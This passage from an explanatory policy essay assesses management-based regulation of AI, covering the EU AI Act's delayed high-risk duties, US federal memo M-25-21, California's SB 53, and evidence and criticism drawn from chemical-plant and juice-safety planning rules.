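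The NIST framework and the ISO standard are management-based in content, but neither is regulation in the sense of the 2003 theory, because a firm can ignore them without penalty. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the more formal of the two, must assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and societies, document its system and have management review it. Certificates come from independent certifiers rather than ISO, and the organisation pays them, so they have the same reason to be lenient as the private auditors in the 2003 paper. A certificate also covers only the management system, and an organisation with a well-run system can still produce a model with serious faults.

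### The EU's delayed duties

The AI Act applies to providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Article 9, which Coglianese and Crum quote, requires providers of these systems to run a "continuous iterative process". They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and watch for new risks after release. They must also adopt measures against these risks and consider how much knowledge and training users are likely to have.

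For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale. AI in products like medical devices goes through the product's existing checks, which an outside body often performs.

None of this binds anyone yet. The EU adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with a timeline updated in October 2026.

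Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The delay suggests that flexible rules have a practical limit, because many firms want detailed guidance on what an adequate risk-management process looks like before they have to run one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because their main effect was delay.

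Other parts of the Act do apply. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Coglianese and Crum classify it as a guardrail. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine bans. Eight took effect in February 2025, including the bans on social scoring and on building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

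The ninth ban is partly management-based regulation, although it isn't called that. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a provider may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without reasonable and adequate safeguards. To comply with the second part, the provider has to anticipate misuse, choose safeguards, keep them up to date and respond to reports.

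Coglianese and Crum also count Article 10 as a guardrail because it sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of training data. This classification is more doubtful, since the Act requires properties "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

They say little about the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which bears more directly on their case for regulating foundation models. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents, under the oversight of the Commission's AI Office. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission hadn't yet requested official standards for these models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which doesn't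 carry the presumption of compliance.

### American agencies' own AI

Coglianese and Crum say that Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms. It did lead to requirements for federal agencies. Coglianese praised these in *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, especially those on hiring skilled staff, because agencies can't monitor AI without people who understand it.

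President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the management duties for agencies continued in a new form. That April, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced its Biden-era memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The new memorandum covers nearly all executive agencies, but it excludes AI in national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from its risk-management practices.

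The threshold is "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. For these uses an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system for harm;
4. train its operators;
5. keep suitable human oversight;
6. offer human review and appeals where appropriate;
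7. take feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. These requirements are close to Coglianese and Crum's list. In *Management-Based Oversight of the Automated State*, a chapter on AI impact assessment and auditing in the public sector, Coglianese and Shaikh (2025) treat such assessments as a form of management-based oversight.

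In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese compares AI impact assessments to the environmental assessments agencies carry out under the National Environmental Policy Act. That Act is only a planning mandate, because it makes an agency study the damage a project may do but lets the project go ahead anyway. M-25-21 adds an implementation mandate by requiring an agency to stop using a high-impact system if it can't adequately reduce the risks.

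Most of the checking happens inside the agency. A reviewer who took no part in developing the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the explicit duty to disclose waivers is new. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices.

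An agency that polices itself can also interpret the threshold narrowly. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Alder (2026) reported that the federal personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management. Two months later, in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a prohibition. This power alarmed the experts she cited, and it goes further than the waiver in M-25-21, which covers only the risk-management practices for high-impact AI.

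### California and frontier developers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts management duties on private companies. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds are easier to check than Coglianese and Crum's questions about use and setting, but the size of a model and its developer is only a rough guide to the danger.

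Each of these developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides what level of risk requires action, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The company sets those risk levels itself. It must review the framework at least once a year.

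SB 53 imposes both a planning and an implementation mandate, because the company must follow the framework it publishes. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, two safeguards that Coglianese and Lazer recommended in 2003 to keep firms honest in their analysis. It doesn't require state approval of the framework or an independent audit, so officials depend heavily on what the company and its employees tell them.

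## Does it reduce risk, and what do critics say?

Management duties for AI are too new for anyone to know whether they make it safer, but factories and food processors have had similar duties for decades. Coglianese and Crum rely on two studies from those industries, one on toxic chemicals and one on fruit juice.

### Evidence from factories and juice

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made industrial plants plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences among states as a natural experiment. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those covered by the laws with changes at those elsewhere. The covered plants reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies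 for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite an earlier chapter by Bennear, which found that covered plants cut their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

The comparison group makes this fairly strong evidence. A recession or a new federal law would affect plants in both groups, so neither could easily explain the gap. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted their programs, also found strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution.

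Some doubts remain about this evidence. The states chose to pass these laws, perhaps because their industries or voters were already changing. The release figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory, and a total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a very poisonous one.

The second study examines FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), a rule that extended the HACCP system to juice processors. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They took the change in illnesses linked to juice and subtracted the change in a comparison group that the rule didn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimate that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compare favourably with its costs.

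The final phase of the rule took effect in January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone* (2003), so the data include at most five years of the rule in full force. The rule also combined planning with a performance standard. Processors had to achieve a 100,000-fold reduction in the most resistant pathogens, an industry spokesman told Just Food. The study's estimate doesn't separate the illnesses prevented by this standard from those prevented by planning. Bennear's study is therefore the better guide to what planning duties can achieve.

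### Weaker evidence

Much of the other evidence compares conditions before and after a rule, with no comparison group. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP began, but the USDA introduced limits on *Salmonella* at the same time. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but about half of that period came before the first of the two federal accident-prevention rules, which dates from 1992. Massachusetts credits its Toxics Use Reduction Act with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, yet many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable program. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that none of these figures control for other causes.

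A voluntary program for metal finishers shows how misleading such comparisons can be. About 300 firms joined and could show improvements since 1992. The legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements had come before the program started in 1998.

A survey also supports the Massachusetts Act. Monica Becker and Ken Geiser found in 1997 that about 80% of the facilities surveyed reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. This is encouraging because the Act doesn't require them to carry out any. But managers have a reason to make their facilities look good, and a single cheap project would count. The survey also doesn't show how many projects the facilities would have carried out without the Act. Bennear's data came from the plants too, but she could compare them with plants not subject to the laws, and a general tendency to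 report flattering results would affect both groups.

Coglianese and Nash discuss four studies of efforts to improve firms' environmental management, including Bennear's and Johnston's, and conclude that the effects ranged "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". They recommend seriously considering these strategies but say the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for the strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

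Some twenty years later, Coglianese wants management-based regulation to be the main way to regulate AI. The two positions are compatible, because environmental regulators can often measure emissions or require known equipment, and he thinks AI regulators usually can't do the equivalent. But this means his case for using it on AI depends more on the weakness of the alternatives than on evidence that it works very well.

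### What carries over to AI

Bennear's result answers one basic objection, because it suggests that a law can change what firms do by making them study a problem, even when they know far more than the regulator. This mechanism isn't specific to chemicals. An AI company required to look for problems could also discover that a cheap change to its training data removes a fault that was annoying its customers.

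Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a management-based rule makes AI safer, and Coglianese and Crum cite no such test. The EU's duties for high-risk systems haven't begun, and California's SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year. Even with more time, researchers would struggle to copy Bennear's design. SB 53 covers only a few large developers, and they sell much the same models everywhere, so there is no obvious group of firms the law doesn't affect to compare them with.

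The studies also come from fields where researchers could count the harm, whereas in theory this kind of regulation suits problems where harm is hard to measure. This conflict is smaller than it looks, because a harm can be measurable enough to evaluate a rule even when regulators cannot attribute it to a particular firm to enforce a performance standard. For example, health officials can count the illnesses linked to juice nationwide without knowing which plant caused each one. The central repository of AI incidents that Coglianese and Crum suggest could provide similar national counts.

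A National Academies committee examined rules for pipelines and other dangerous industries and found it hard to gauge how well the rules work, because they aim to limit "statistically rare catastrophes", according to Safety+Health's *Clarity of design can boost effectiveness of safety regs in high-hazard industries*. Researchers can study smaller accidents instead. Paul Kleindorfer, for example, analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities to learn what drives accident rates. AI researchers could do the same with minor incidents, though a company that prevents most small failures may still be unprepared for a major one.

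### Plans that stay on paper

The most common criticism is that firms will produce the documents and change little else. Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 model of a firm's decision helps show when that is likely. They developed it for industries like food and chemicals, so applying it to an AI developer is an inference, and the figures below are invented.

Suppose it would cost a developer $2 million to study a new AI system's risks properly. The developer expects the study to recommend delaying the release for two months of extra safety work. The delay would cost the developer $50 million and save it only $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, because most of the benefit would go to strangers whom the system might otherwise harm. The developer's payoff from carrying out the plan, M in the model, is therefore minus $45 million.

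With no penalties, the developer skips the study and saves $2 million. If the law punishes only a failure to plan, the developer pays for the study but does not act on it. If the law punishes only a failure to carry out the plan, the developer never makes one. To make the developer delay, the regulator needs an expected penalty of more than $45 million for not carrying out the plan and more than $47 million for not planning at all, since a developer that skips the study also saves its $2 million cost. This is the model's Scenario D, which implies that the regulator must enforce both planning and implementation.

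SB 53 imposes both duties, but its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer in this position would find it cheaper to break its own framework and pay, unless the state could prove dozens of violations or the scandal drove customers away. The developer could also write a framework that never promises to delay a release. Larger penalties wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would be following its framework.

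Some safety measures bring a better private return. A developer may gain a great deal from preventing its AI system from leaking customers' files, and may need little pressure to do so. The model predicts trouble where the harm falls on outsiders and the remedy is expensive. Many participants at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise made a similar point about pollution. They thought the most significant improvements required large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that management duties alone would bring these about.

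Food inspection shows how a planning rule can turn into paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit fish processors only once a year and would check a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the documents. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it. A firm's expertise can make matters worse, because the hazards only it can spot are the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan.

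Coglianese accepts much of this criticism, which is why he and Crum want audits. He and Lazer had earlier suggested more frequent inspections and committees with union or community members. They also argued that an imperfect management-based rule can be worth adopting where other kinds of rule would do no better. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but the rule gives the public little protection if nobody pays for the inspections.

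### Does the effort last?

A firm may begin conscientiously and later lose interest. Coglianese and Nash quote an earlier warning by Coglianese that spreading management systems may not do much by itself to produce "sustained commitment". They also describe research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, in which Robert Kagan and colleagues sorted firms by management style, from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. The more committed firms generally performed better.

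If the results come from commitment, requiring uncommitted firms to adopt the procedures of committed ones may achieve little. Coglianese and Nash leave the question open. Bennear's study gives some reason for optimism, because the state laws applied to willing and unwilling plants alike and the covered plants still did better. The juice study can't show whether effort fades in the long run, because its data end about five years after the rule took full effect.

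Coglianese and Crum's remedy is to require firms to update their plans continually. Updating matters more for AI developers than for most factories, since a risk assessment can become obsolete when the developer releases its next model. But staff may come to treat updating as a routine and change only the date and a few product names. An auditor could guard against this by asking what the firm has learned since the last version and which controls it changed as a result.

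### Can regulators judge the plans?

A regulator that can't tell a good plan from a bad one can enforce little beyond the requirement to have a plan. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had this difficulty even though it kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. In a 2002 report that Coglianese and Lazer discuss, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate HACCP plans. They could check only whether a plant followed its plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

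The USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them. The most common fault, found in 42 of those plants, was an incomplete hazard analysis, which is the first step of the process and the one all later steps depend on. The sample was less than 1% of the plants the department inspected and may not have been typical.

A backlog like this would be worse for AI. Coglianese and Lazer warn that slow reviews either lock firms into old plans or leave new ones unexamined for years. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) advises regulators to choose a type of rule that suits the problem, the industry, and their own capacity to enforce it. By that standard, a government that won't hire people who can assess AI systems has a weak case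 for management-based regulation.

Coglianese has long treated staffing as part of the approach, and he and Crum would let third parties do some of the auditing. One case suggests that capable outsiders can challenge a developer's account of its own risks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting with access to non-public material from the company, and has published its disagreements.

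However, Anthropic chose to give METR that access. METR can publish its disagreements, but it can't make the company change its plans, and it can't inspect a company that refuses.

### Vague duties and detailed ones

Critics can attack a management-based rule as too vague, which makes it easier for a firm to win over its inspector, or as too detailed, which takes away the firm's flexibility. Vagueness also makes it harder to recognise repeat offenders. The 2002 audit found that USDA inspectors hadn't consistently identified repeated violations, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the kind of rule also contributed. When each plant has its own plan, each violation is different, and a standard database can't easily show that two of them have the same cause.

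The FDA's non-binding guidance for fish processors shows how an agency can find a middle level of detail. It describes measures that would probably make a plan acceptable. A processor may use other measures that are equally safe, but it must show scientifically that they are adequate. Under similar guidance for AI, a small developer could follow the recommended tests, and a developer with a better idea would have to prove that it worked. The agency would still need someone who could judge the proof.

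Capture could also happen when officials write the rule. One participant at Coglianese and Nash's workshop said industry pressure had weakened even government-run management programs during implementation. The risk seems greater for frontier AI, where a few companies have most of the knowledge officials would need. Outside experts and published drafts would help, because officials could then check the companies' advice against another source.

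### Does it favour the largest companies?

Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, argue that management-based regulation of AI may lead to monopoly or oligopoly. They sort technologies by how well engineers understand them. Early aircraft were an "art" that advanced by trial and error, search-engine optimisation is a "craft", and semiconductor manufacturing is a "science". They argue that management-based regulation suits crafts, but that applying it to an art lets the leading companies shape the rules in their favour and shut out competitors.

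Wu and Liu don't address Coglianese by name, and their main example of management-based regulation, the American approach, doesn't fit his definition. They classify it as management-based because the White House met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and asked leading companies for voluntary commitments. No law made those companies analyse risks or follow a plan. Coglianese and Nash use the term "management-based regulation" only for government programs that require better management, not for those that just encourage it. Wu and Liu also classify the EU's AI Act as technology-based regulation, although its central duty for high-risk systems is to run a risk-management process.

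Wu and Liu's framework leads them to disagree with Coglianese about foundation models, which they consider an art. For arts they recommend rigid technological standards, as the US Environmental Protection Agency imposed when it made carmakers install catalytic converters. Coglianese would reply that regulators don't know what to require. A catalytic converter deals with one well-defined problem, exhaust fumes, but no single component of a foundation model would deal with fraud, bad medical advice and cyberattacks. Wu and Liu consider developing AI applications a craft, so they are closer to Coglianese on that subject than their warning about monopoly suggests.

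Compliance costs are a more serious concern. Wu and Liu mention an AI start-up that reported spending over 40% of its budget on compliance, compared with a software-industry norm of 15%. They use this one company as an example of overly strict regulation in general, so it doesn't show what a planning duty costs. But a small company may need nearly as much paperwork as a large one for the same product, and has less revenue to pay for it. Coglianese and Nash also doubt that small and medium-sized firms can manage their risks as well as large multinationals do.

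One participant at their workshop guessed that the paperwork for the federal chemical-accident rule took firms close to 100,000 hours of management time a year. That is under seven hours for each of the more than 15,000 facilities covered. The figure is rough and leaves out the cost of making a plant safer, but it suggests that planning paperwork need not ruin a small firm. An AI developer would probably need far more time, because its products change faster and would need repeated testing.

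Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them or asking less of them. SB 53 reserves its main duties for large frontier developers, so it is unlikely to keep start-ups out of the market. Lawmakers can't so easily exempt small companies from a rule based on how people use a product, because a start-up's medical software can injure a patient as badly as a large company's. Coglianese and Crum propose matching the duties to the danger, which would spare small companies with harmless products but still require those with dangerous ones to pay for careful management.
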